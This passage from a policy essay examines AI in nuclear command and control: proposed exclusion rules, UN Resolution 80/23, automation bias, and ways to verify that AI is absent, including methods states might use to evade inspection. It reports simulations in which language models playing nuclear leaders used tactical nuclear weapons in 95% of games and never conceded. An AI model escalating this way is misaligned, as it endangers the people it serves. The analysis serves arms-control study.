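A transfer of sovereignty could change the legal position. A treaty that Britain and Mauritius signed in May 2025 would transfer the archipelago to Mauritius and leave Britain in control of the base for 99 years. Mauritius is a party to the African treaty, which bans stationing nuclear weapons on a member's territory but lets members decide whether to allow visits. Once the island was Mauritian, a visit by a nuclear-armed bomber could be lawful, but storing nuclear bombs there would be very hard to reconcile with the zone. No provision of the African treaty would let inspectors onto the base to check whether bombs were stored there.

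### The Middle East zone

Iran and Egypt proposed a nuclear-weapon-free zone for the Middle East at the UN General Assembly in 1974. More than fifty years later, there is no draft that every state in the region is willing to negotiate on.

Israel is the main reason the Middle East has no nuclear-weapon-free zone. It is the only country in the region that is thought to have nuclear weapons and the only one that has not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Common outside estimates put its arsenal at about 90 weapons, though it neither confirms nor denies having any. Israeli governments have supported a zone in principle but want peace and mutual recognition first. They point out that Iraq, Libya and Syria ran secret nuclear programmes while they were members of the treaty. Egypt and other Arab states reply that Israel's arsenal is an obstacle to peace, and that waiting for peace would delay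 a zone indefinitely.

Diplomatic pressure has not ended this disagreement over what should come first. In 1995 the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty adopted a resolution calling for a Middle East zone, as part of the bargain that made the treaty permanent. In 2010 they agreed to hold a regional conference in 2012, but in November 2012 the United States announced that it could not take place. The United Nations began holding its own conferences in 2019, but Israel and the United States declined to attend.

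Support elsewhere is nearly unanimous but means very little for this zone. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) records that the General Assembly endorsed the zone by 173 votes to 3, with 3 abstentions, after Israel and the United States asked for a vote. The resolutions on the Latin American and African zones passed without a vote.

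The Middle East could in theory copy the waiver, letting willing states bind themselves now, but this would not help much. Mexico and its partners accepted a new obligation when they went first in the 1960s, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not yet exist. Every Middle Eastern state except Israel has already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. A zone without Israel would mostly repeat that promise, and Arab governments would give up a bargaining chip they have held since 1974.

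### Whom a zone binds

Samuel and colleagues argue that the zones remove nuclear weapons from the options open to future leaders under pressure. That is plausible but hard to confirm, since the evidence would be a crisis in which nobody considered the bomb. There is stronger evidence for the narrower claim that the zones have held on to states that had already decided against nuclear weapons. No zone has taken them from a state that still wanted them. Argentina and Brazil stayed out while they were interested in nuclear technology without inspectors, and joined after they lost that interest. South Africa and Kazakhstan disarmed before they joined. Israel, which wants to keep the weapons it is believed to have, has stayed away.

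The waiver is still worth copying for AI. A group of governments could agree to keep AI out of some function and be bound at once, while the conditions would still apply to those that insist on waiting. Tlatelolco took 35 years to expand from a willing core to the whole region, and it probably would not have done so if the first eleven states had waited for Brazil. ASEAN's experience with the Bangkok protocol shows the drawback of waiting for everyone.

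An agreement among the first states to join helps most when those states benefit from each other's restraint. Latin American states mainly feared a nuclear arms race among themselves, so an agreement among neighbours dealt with much of the danger even before the nuclear powers had promised anything. If the danger comes from a few states with advanced military AI, a treaty among the others would leave out the states that pose it, like a Middle East zone without Israel. UN majorities for human control over AI in nuclear command and regional declarations against autonomous weapons may have the same weakness.

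Transit would also be a problem for a ban on AI. If a government banned AI from a function on its territory, its allies' aircraft, ships and networks would still pass through, carrying software the allies would not describe. The government could trust its allies, as Australia did, or refuse them entry unless it was satisfied that they complied, as New Zealand did. New Zealand's approach needs no inspectors, but it depends on the host being able to refuse entry, and a foreign model that affects a country through a data link may not need permission to enter.

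## AI in nuclear command and control

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) are the systems that warn a government of attack, inform its leaders, and carry and authenticate its nuclear orders. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, which is probably the closest states have come to an agreement excluding AI from a domain. None of them has agreed to keep AI out of the warnings, assessments and plans that a leader would rely on when deciding whether to use nuclear weapons.

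The boundaries of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) are hard to define. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems. Many systems outside the nuclear forces, including conventional sensors and intelligence networks, also feed information into NC3.

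### From a warning to a launch

The United States has published more about its procedures than the other nuclear powers have, so its system is the easiest to follow. A Russian missile launched from a silo would take about 30 minutes to reach an American city, and one launched from a submarine near the coast would take perhaps half that.

Infrared satellites would detect the heat of the missile's engine within about a minute, and ground radars would detect the missile itself some minutes later. Computers combine these signals, work out where the missile came from and estimate where it will land, using rules that engineers wrote in advance. Machine learning could help tell an attack from a space launch or a sensor fault, and add other evidence, such as intercepted messages or troop movements.

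Officers at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, have a few minutes to state how confident they are that an apparent attack is real. An AI system could suggest a confidence level. This would be decision support, which is software that sorts information or recommends action while a human formally decides.

If the attack looks real, the president joins an emergency conference with military commanders and hears options that planners prepared in peacetime. A president who wants to launch American missiles before Russian warheads destroy them may have only about six minutes to decide. AI could draft the options, rank them or predict how Russia would respond to each.

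To order a launch, the president reads a code from a card as proof of identity. Nobody else has to approve the order. The Pentagon's command centre turns it into a short coded message and sends it over several radio, satellite and cable networks. Launch crews compare the message with codes from a safe. In the underground centres that control land-based missiles, two officers then have to turn their keys together. Much of the transmission is already automatic, and AI could route the order around damaged links or detect intruders in the network.

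Accounts differ on how much AI is entering nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Shanahan saw no evidence in 2025 that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into NC3, though he thought it likely within a decade. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces are racing to do it. They may partly disagree about what counts as direct. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping it subordinate to humans. The security website War on the Rocks mentions some work on AI for NC3 cybersecurity, but says the Pentagon is mainly interested in using AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

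### Russia's Perimeter system

Perimeter, the best-known automated part of any NC3 system, is much older than modern AI. The Soviet Union brought it into service in 1985 because its leaders feared that an American strike might kill them before they could order retaliation. Western writers often call it the Dead Hand, which is also the title of David Hoffman's 2009 history of the late Cold War arms race.

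In Hoffman's account, Soviet leaders would switch Perimeter on during a crisis. It would then look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as light, radiation and ground tremors, and check whether the communication lines to the military leadership still worked. If it detected explosions and the lines had failed, a small crew in a deep bunker could, without further orders, launch command rockets that would fly across the country broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet designers considered a version with no crew, but the leadership rejected it. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but how it works today is secret.

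Whether an AI exclusion covers Perimeter depends on how the treaty defines AI. In *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, Mennesson and Harjani (2026) use "AI" in this setting for systems trained on large datasets, not systems that follow programmed rules. A treaty with that definition would not cover Perimeter as Hoffman describes it, even though Perimeter comes closer to launching without a national leader than any AI known to be in service.

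A rule requiring a human to make the launch decision would cover Perimeter, but Russia could say that it already complies because the bunker crew are human. It could also defend a version without a crew by arguing that the leader who switched it on had made the decision in advance. A useful rule would therefore have to specify who decides and when, for example by requiring the head of state or a named successor to decide after the warning arrives.

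### Three possible rules

An agreement could set the boundary in at least three places. A total exclusion would keep AI out of every part of nuclear command, control and communications. A launch exclusion would keep it out of authorising and carrying out a nuclear strike but allow it in warning and planning. A human-decision rule would require a person to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, whatever software is involved before or afterwards.

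| Use of AI | Total exclusion | Launch exclusion | Human-decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying a satellite or radar signal | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Estimating whether an attack is real | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Drafting and ranking options for the president | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Confirming that an order comes from the president | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
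| Routing the order to launch crews | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Launching missiles after a human order | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Ordering a strike without a human decision | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The total exclusion removes the most AI but has the least certain boundary. It would have to define AI and list the systems that belong to NC3. Armed forces would also have to give up harmless uses, such as predicting when a radio will need repair. AI outside NC3 could still influence the decision. An intelligence agency might use a language model to help write a report on Russian intentions, and the report might reach the president's advisers without any mention of the model. Shanahan considers this kind of indirect influence "all but certain".

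The launch exclusion is easier to define because it covers only authentication, transmission and launch, which are carried out by known people with known equipment. Governments have shown much less interest in using AI for these acts than for warning and planning, so they would give up little by accepting the exclusion, and it would change little. The ban on seabed missiles likewise covers something states can easily do without.

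Governments have endorsed only the human-decision rule, which forbids something none of them is known to want. Leaders have no obvious reason to give up the decision, and authoritarian leaders may have the least. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, can authorize a launch. The rule also does not restrict any current AI project or require a definition of AI. Because governments have only declared the rule, without providing for verification, they have not had to face Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between proving compliance and revealing secrets.

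*Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su and Chernavski, SIPRI, 2025) proposes that governments go further by determining how much human control is necessary and setting red lines for how much and what type of AI nuclear systems may use. That could produce a rule broader than the launch exclusion but narrower than the total exclusion, such as a ban on AI that estimates whether an attack is real.

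### What governments have promised

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the first time the United States and China had jointly said so. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, from the Singapore research school RSIS, points out that the statement covers only that decision, not the use of AI elsewhere in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

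The United States, Britain and France made an older and wider promise in August 2022, when they told the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference that they would keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" seems to extend the promise to warning and assessment. But involvement is a weak requirement, because an officer who glances at a computer's conclusion and passes it on is involved. The paper containing the promise did not mention AI. Shanahan adds that the first draft of a later American declaration on military AI contained almost the same sentence, but that the final version did not refer to nuclear weapons.

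Britain's defence AI strategy of June 2022 promised human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". This wording does not rule out AI in those systems. France cited the joint 2022 promise again in its report to the 2026 review conference.

The US Congress put a version of the principle into law in the defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year. Section 1638 states that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. This is a statement of policy and does not ban any particular system. In May 2026 the Trump administration said it would keep a human "in the loop" in all cases when informing and executing the president's decisions.

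The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* cites a 2012 Pentagon definition, under which a weapon has a human "in the loop" if an operator must select and authorise each target. A human "on the loop" can only step in to stop the machine. The definition fits a gun or a missile battery better than it fits a president who chooses among plans prepared by other people and perhaps by machines.

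Russia told the 2026 review conference that human involvement and judgement play a decisive role in its nuclear forces, with strict oversight by its highest military and political leaders. China said in a November 2025 white paper that humans must take ultimate responsibility and that all relevant weapons must be under human control. India said in February 2026 that decisions on nuclear weapons would remain under human control, and Pakistan has supported the same principle. The Arms Control Association lists no statement by Israel or North Korea.

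These promises differ more than their wording suggests. Pakistan endorses "meaningful human control", but Russia does not want that phrase in international agreements because it has no clear legal definition. According to the Arms Control Association, as of July 2026 the nuclear-armed states had not agreed on definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and the major ones were not discussing how to put the principle of human control into practice.

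### Resolution 80/23

States without nuclear weapons have tried to turn the promises into a common standard. Mexico led the drafting of a UN General Assembly resolution and proposed it in October 2025 with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. Four of the six belong to nuclear-weapon-free zones. Mexico assured the other delegations that the text created no new process and would cost the UN nothing, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

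The UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The resolution demands that humans keep "control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology", and so accepts that AI will be in NC3. It urges the nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that these systems will not autonomously initiate decisions to use nuclear weapons. The resolution is not legally binding. The subject is on the Assembly's agenda again for 2026.

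No nuclear-armed state voted for it. Mennesson and Harjani give the following votes and reasons.

| State | Vote | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | The text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for NC3 |
| United Kingdom | Against | Same as the United States |
| France | Against | Same as the United States |
| Russia | Against | Premature before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves |
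| China | Abstained | Similar to the other nuclear-weapon states |
| India | Abstained | None reported |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text left out risks beyond NC3 and ignored differences in how states run their systems and disclose information |
| Israel | Against | None reported |
| North Korea | Against | None reported |

The American, British and French objection is accurate. The resolution's preamble lists several dangers of AI in NC3, including hallucinations and shorter response times, but the only specific benefits it names are for nuclear disarmament, such as better verification. Still, this seems a weak reason to vote against a demand so close to what the three governments had already promised. Mennesson and Harjani suggest that the nuclear-weapon states wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct.

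Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI in the same session, after supporting a similar one in 2024. It objected that this resolution could lead to a "global governance regime" with central control over the technology. The vote on NC3 may therefore reflect views on who should write rules for AI as much as views on human control of nuclear weapons.

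### Whether a human decision is enough

On the night of 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the warning centre, reported a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the new satellite system. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

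A rule that a human must make the final launch decision would not have required a human in Petrov's role, although people often cite him as proof that humans should keep control. His task was assessment, and he had no authority to launch. Under that rule, which governments have endorsed, a state could give his task to an AI system as long as someone higher up made the final decision. That person would then receive the system's conclusion without doubts like Petrov's.

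Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer over other evidence or one's own judgement, increases the danger. In a 1999 experiment by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, volunteers monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Those with a highly reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than those with no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to flag and followed its advice when other instruments showed it was wrong. The volunteers were not military officers, so the size of the effect may differ in a warning centre.

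Trained crews have made similar mistakes. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and the operators had very little time to question the result. A president with six minutes to decide would have more time than they did, but less practice with the equipment and less direct access to the raw data.

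In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), a September speech in Washington, Shanahan argued that the most serious risks may come from AI changing what commanders believe to be true and speeding up decision-making, rather than from giving AI authority over the weapons. In his view, the newest models increase automation bias. If he is right, the human-decision rule addresses the risk that is easiest to describe but not the more serious ones.

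Simulations give some idea of what an AI adviser might recommend. For *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne, who teaches strategy at King's College London, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear-armed states. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against one another, totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model reviewed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

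At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model in any game chose any of the eight available options for making concessions or surrendering. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when the game had a known final turn.

These results are weaker evidence about real NC3 than the 95% figure suggests. Twenty-one games is a small sample, the states were fictional, and nothing real was at stake. More capable models were available by late 2026 and might behave differently. Above all, Payne tested AI in the role of the leader, which every rule in the table above would forbid. The simulations are relevant to the human-decision rule only if a similar model prepares the leader's options. If those options included no concession, the leader could choose freely among them and still escalate. Kimball has the same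 worry about commanders who get "algorithm-generated menus" when short of time.

### The case for AI in NC3

Governments and some experts reply that keeping AI out could also be dangerous. Herbert Lin, a Stanford specialist in cyber policy, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that AI could improve planning, predictive maintenance and nuclear surety, the measures that keep weapons safe and under authorised control. Because international limits on AI would be hard to verify, Lin gives more attention to limits that states impose on themselves. He also thinks AI could help strengthen human oversight.

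Despite his warnings, Shanahan sees clear value and little risk in using AI for warhead design, safety and security. He also lists better early warning among AI's possible stabilising effects, though he thinks the harm from faster decisions and less human involvement would probably outweigh the benefits. A total exclusion of AI would rule out all of these uses, including those that hardly anyone considers dangerous.

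Early warning is the harder case. If AI confirmed or dismissed an alarm two minutes sooner, the president would have two more minutes to think. But the armed forces might use those minutes to plan a faster response, and a rival who noticed might speed up as well. Kimball would rather states reduce the time pressure directly by giving up postures that call for prompt retaliation. A government that does not need to launch before the enemy's warheads land has much less use for faster warning.

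There is also a statistical limit on what better sensors can do. Let *p* be the chance of an attack on a given day, *d* the chance that the warning system detects a real attack, and *f* the chance of a false alarm on a day without one. The chance that an alarm is real is then

*dp* / [*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

Suppose a warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, an alarm has only about a 1% chance of being real. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, they would occur about once in 270 years, and the chance that an alarm was real would rise to about 9%. That would be a clear improvement, but officers should still assume that an alarm on an ordinary day is false.

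Now suppose that in a crisis the chance of an attack is one in a thousand. With the original sensors, an alarm is about 91% likely to be real. These numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on people's estimate of the enemy's intentions before the alarm sounds. That estimate comes largely from intelligence analysis. Armed forces are already adopting AI for this work, and none of the exclusions that governments have endorsed would cover it.

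Nobody knows how an AI warning system would perform in a real attack. Mennesson and Harjani note that there is little data for training or testing one, so a system that does well in simulations may fail in use. Engineers can train such a system on missile tests and space launches, but not on a real, large nuclear attack by an enemy trying to deceive it.

### Talks and proposals in 2026

The nuclear powers made little diplomatic progress on these issues in 2026. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended on 22 May without agreement on a final document, although its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. Officials from the five nuclear-weapon states met in New York in the week of 5 October. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026), none of the five governments has publicly described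 what they discussed. The list of topics that France, which chaired the talks, had announced in April included strategic risks and nuclear testing but did not mention AI. Russia argues that the nuclear-weapon states should discuss AI among themselves first, but its argument is weaker because they are not known to be doing so.

The United States and China have dealt with AI separately. Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that it was on the agenda when Xi Jinping visited the White House in September. On 19 November, Xi, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their joint statement set out no steps for doing so, and mentions no commitment on AI. Kimball's *A New Start,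 or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls the result useful but "woefully insufficient", and notes that the five nuclear-weapon states have had a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

Proposals from outside government are more ambitious. In July, a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts issued an appeal from Rome urging governments to act now against the reckless integration of AI into nuclear operations. Kimball supports the appeal and wants the major nuclear-armed states to commit formally to effective human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, ideally in a binding agreement. A treaty would be harder to abandon than a leaders' statement, but unless it defined human control, each state could keep interpreting the phrase in its own favour.

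Kimball also proposes technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers in command systems that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. A firebreak might, for example, prevent software that recommends targets from sending anything to the network that carries launch orders. This would build a launch exclusion into the equipment, so compliance would not depend on an officer remembering the rule in a crisis. A firebreak would not stop a human from acting on a misleading recommendation. For that, Kimball suggests regular reports by military officials on their use of AI in nuclear operations, along with independent audits.

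Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, published in September, has an American author, Melanie Sisson of Brookings, and a Chinese author, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes their proposals. Jiang wants explicit red lines against AI that independently decides to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacks nuclear command systems. Sisson would give only humans the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications. Both proposals therefore extend the exclusion of AI beyond a state's own nuclear command systems to its actions against its rival's.

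Jiang also asks the two governments to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of machine autonomy. This would fix the main weakness of the 2024 affirmation, at least between the two of them. He also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, but Chinese officials did not answer American calls during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days. An AI incident could be over long before then. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

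Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, started a project in November to find agreements on AI and nuclear weapons that Beijing and Washington might both accept. The centre's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that such agreements may be easier to reach than either traditional arms control or broader rules for AI. It responds to the objection that the technology changes too quickly by saying that armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now would apply to capabilities that remain unsettled for years rather than months.

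That is persuasive for the equipment that carries launch orders, which armed forces replace slowly and test for a long time. It is less persuasive for the analysts who inform the president's advisers, because analysts can start using a new language model as soon as their agency allows it. Shanahan's modest remedy is to require analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, which a government could do without waiting for a treaty.

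## Checking that AI is absent from a closed military system

Suppose two nuclear powers agree to keep AI out of the equipment that authenticates and sends launch orders. To verify compliance, each would have to confirm that the other's computers contain no AI, even though their contents are secret, and that nobody will install it after the inspectors leave.

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) gives three reasons why it is hard to check that a closed military system contains no AI: AI runs without any outward sign, machine learning produces code that even talented engineers cannot decipher, and states guard their algorithms closely. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, the physicists Gubrud and Altmann (2013) called it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon's software has no autonomous option.

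Verification does not have to be perfect. Mittelsteadt quotes Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought it should reveal any militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond and deny the violator the benefit. A weaker check can still deter a government that is unsure whether it would be caught. But Nitze's standard is hard to meet for launch software, because the first sign of a violation could be a nuclear launch.

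### Declarations and demonstrations

The least intrusive method is for governments to publish their doctrine and declare, site by site, which computers handle warnings and orders and what software they run. A declaration alone doesn't prove compliance, but *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) points out that a detailed one forces a cheating state to tell a detailed lie. If a state reports only its total number of missiles, a rival has to know about many of its bases to disprove the figure, whereas one inspection may be enough if the state reports a number for each base.

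Syria told the IAEA's nuclear inspectors that it had bought large amounts of the mineral barite for radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents gave the purpose as acid filtration. The IAEA concluded that Syria had very likely been building a secret reactor. A false declaration about AI could similarly conflict with a contract or a job advertisement.

A list of sites is itself sensitive. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, but a command post's survival may depend on keeping its location secret.

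A host could also demonstrate its launch procedure, much as some missile treaties require states to display weapons to inspectors or open roofs so that satellites can see the weapons inside. In a drill, officers would receive an order, compare codes and turn their keys while foreign inspectors watched. This would show that people can carry out the procedure, but it would also reveal how long each step takes, which could help an enemy plan to disrupt it.

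A drill would not show that the crew always works this way. Gubrud and Altmann write that making a partly autonomous weapon fully autonomous could be as simple as throwing a software switch, and the host would leave that switch off during a visit. The drill would also start when the order arrives, so inspectors would learn nothing about any software that helps produce the warning or the president's options.

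### Chips, cables and approved code

Inspectors could learn more by examining the hardware. They could look for AI chips, count the processors and check which cables enter the room. A console with an old processor and no outside connection cannot run a large language model or connect to one elsewhere.

Mittelsteadt suggests that the host make the subsystems that perform a critical function, such as firing, transparent to inspectors and keep the rest closed. Inspectors would assume that the closed parts contain AI and check only where the open parts get their instructions. If the firing circuit responds only to a switch that a person turns, software in the closed parts cannot fire the weapon.

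This method would suit an agreement that covers only authentication, transmission and launch, and inspectors could use it to check the "firebreaks" that Kimball proposes. The host would have to reveal part of the wiring of its launch system, which it would be very reluctant to show an enemy. The method would not work for decision support, because an officer who accepts a software recommendation still gives the instruction, and inspectors who traced it back would find a human source.

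Limits on hardware also miss small models. A program that classifies radar tracks can run on an ordinary processor, so a room without AI chips may still contain AI.

Limits on network links have a similar weakness. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose restricting the data flowing in and out of a group of chips, so that the group can still answer text queries but cannot take part in a large training run. In a command post, the treaty would need to stop the answers too. A recommendation to launch is a few words long, so any cable that can carry the launch order could also carry the recommendation.

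Mittelsteadt has two ideas for keeping a system compliant after the inspectors leave. One uses a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anybody alters the file. Inspectors could record the hash of approved software and check it again on later visits without rereading the software. But somebody would have to examine the software once, and every security update would change the hash.

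The other idea is a monitor that records the faint radiation electronics give off as they run code and reports any change in the pattern. Spies can use the same emissions to work out what a computer is doing, so few governments would want a foreign sensor beside a launch console. Mittelsteadt presents both methods as starting points for engineers and expects a determined state could find ways to deceive either one.

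### Sealed records that a human acted

Gubrud and Altmann propose that states prove, after an attack, that a human ordered it, rather than prove that autonomous software is absent. They designed this five-step scheme for remotely operated weapons such as armed drones.

1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. The state keeps this record.
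2. A device on the console computes a hash of the record and stores it with the time. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its design is public.
3. The console sends the hash and the time to another glass box on the weapon, which separately records when the weapon fires.
4. International inspectors collect the hashes periodically but leave the records with the state.
5. If an attack looks suspicious, the inspectors ask for the record and compute its hash again. A different result means that somebody has changed the record. The command must also have come before the shot.

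*Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) presents a later version of the scheme, in which inspectors could also choose some attacks at random. States would release the records months later, when an enemy could no longer use them. Inspectors might be suspicious of a reaction too fast for a human, or of a drone swarm split into more groups than the available operators could control. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, because armed forces already record their remote attacks.

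The scheme exposes much less than an inspection of the software would. Gubrud and Altmann write that anyone who stole the collected hashes would get "only strings of gibberish". This is true of the hashes, but the times stored with them would show when and how often the weapons fired. The same log in a nuclear warning centre would show how often the centre had an alarm.

A record released months after a nuclear launch would be useless. But warning centres and launch crews work every day, and states could seal records of their drills, alerts and false alarms. After an incident like the one Stanislav Petrov handled in 1983, a rival could then ask for proof that a person had assessed the alarm. This goes beyond what Gubrud and Altmann proposed but would use the same equipment.

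A record of this kind can show that an officer pressed a button, but not that the officer weighed the evidence. Gubrud and Altmann would address this by requiring commanders to have enough information to decide "without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessing of raw data". No missile warning officer could meet that standard, since computers process every satellite signal before a person sees it. The seal protects a record only from later changes, so if a state filmed an officer acting out a decision that software had made, the false record would still get a valid hash. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to systematically study ways of cheating.

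The scheme also depends on secure cryptography. If somebody broke the hash function, a state might be able to write a false record that matched a hash the inspectors already held. A treaty could add digital signatures to identify the device or officer that produced each record, but anyone who broke the signature method could forge the signatures.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced jointly on 5 December 2026 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the weaknesses would affect the seals on a treaty's records. The newer US post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, are not affected. A treaty drafted now should therefore use those standards for its signatures and let inspectors reseal old records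 if a sealing method comes into doubt.

The two companies reported the weaknesses to the US government before they told the public. In a treaty, one party could likewise discover how to forge the seals while the other went on trusting them.

### Challenge inspections and the odds of finding anything

In a challenge inspection, inspectors go to a place they suspect, whether or not the host has declared it. Many states have signed an additional protocol with the IAEA that lets its inspectors visit almost any location, often with 24 hours' notice, and swab surfaces for traces of nuclear material. In Iran, they found uranium particles at three suspected sites, and the government struggled to explain them.

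In 24 hours, a host can remove a machine more easily than all the dust it left behind. Deleted software may also leave traces, but inspectors would probably have to copy the host's disks, including every other secret on them, to find those traces. The host could refuse. The IAEA can report a state that does not let it verify compliance, and an AI treaty could in principle treat refusal as a violation. But refusal would be weak evidence of cheating, because a nuclear power that was complying would also refuse to let a rival copy the disks of its launch system.

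A crisis could also interrupt inspections. START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear forces, let either side suspend almost all verification while it dispersed its forces in a crisis. If governments insisted on a similar clause for command posts, inspections would stop just when bad advice from software would be most dangerous.

Even with full cooperation, inspectors could visit only some of the sites. Suppose a state declares 100 sites, 5 of them hide AI, and inspectors visit 20 at random. If they always recognise AI when it is there, they find nothing only when all 5 offending sites are among the 80 they did not visit. The chance of that is

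(80/100) × (79/99) × (78/98) × (77/97) × (76/96) ≈ 0.32

They therefore find at least one case 68% of the time.

Now suppose they recognise the AI on only 30% of their visits to a site that has it. Each offending site they visit then escapes notice with probability 0.7, and the chance of finding nothing is

0.319 + 0.420(0.7) + 0.207(0.7)² + 0.048(0.7)³ + 0.005(0.7)⁴ ≈ 0.73

The numbers in front of the brackets are the chances that the 20 visits include none, one, two, three or four of the five offending sites. (The chance of including all five is too small to matter.) The inspectors now find at least one case only 27% of the time.

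| Sites visited | Chance of finding a case if inspectors always recognise AI | Chance if they recognise it 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 68% | 27% |
| 40 | 93% | 47% |
| 60 | 99% | 63% |
| 100 | 100% | 83% |

According to Baker, the IAEA aims for a 90–95% chance of detecting the diversion of the most sensitive nuclear material from declared sites. Inspectors who always recognised AI would reach a 90% chance of detecting it by visiting 37 of the 100 sites. Inspectors who recognised it 30% of the time would not reach 90% even if they visited every site. With 20 visits, doubling their recognition rate to 60% would raise the chance of detection to 48%. Doubling the number of visits instead would have about the same effect.

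Repeating the inspections every year would help if inspectors had missed the software by chance. If each round of 20 visits had an independent 27% chance of finding it, five rounds would have a 79% chance. But if inspectors had missed it because the host hid it well, they would probably miss it again the next year.

Inspectors are also less likely to find hidden AI when fewer sites have it, and in a nuclear command system a state might need it at only one site. If only one site hid AI, inspectors making 20 visits would have at most a 20% chance of finding it, or 6% at the lower recognition rate.

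False alarms would matter too. If inspectors wrongly reported AI at 5% of clean sites, a state with no violations would have a 64% chance of facing at least one false accusation over 20 visits.

All these figures apply only if the hidden AI is at a declared site. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria each built secret nuclear facilities while under agreements that had the IAEA check only their declared ones. A nuclear facility is large and needs special materials, whereas a state could run a hidden model in any building with a data link.

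### Whistleblowers and intelligence

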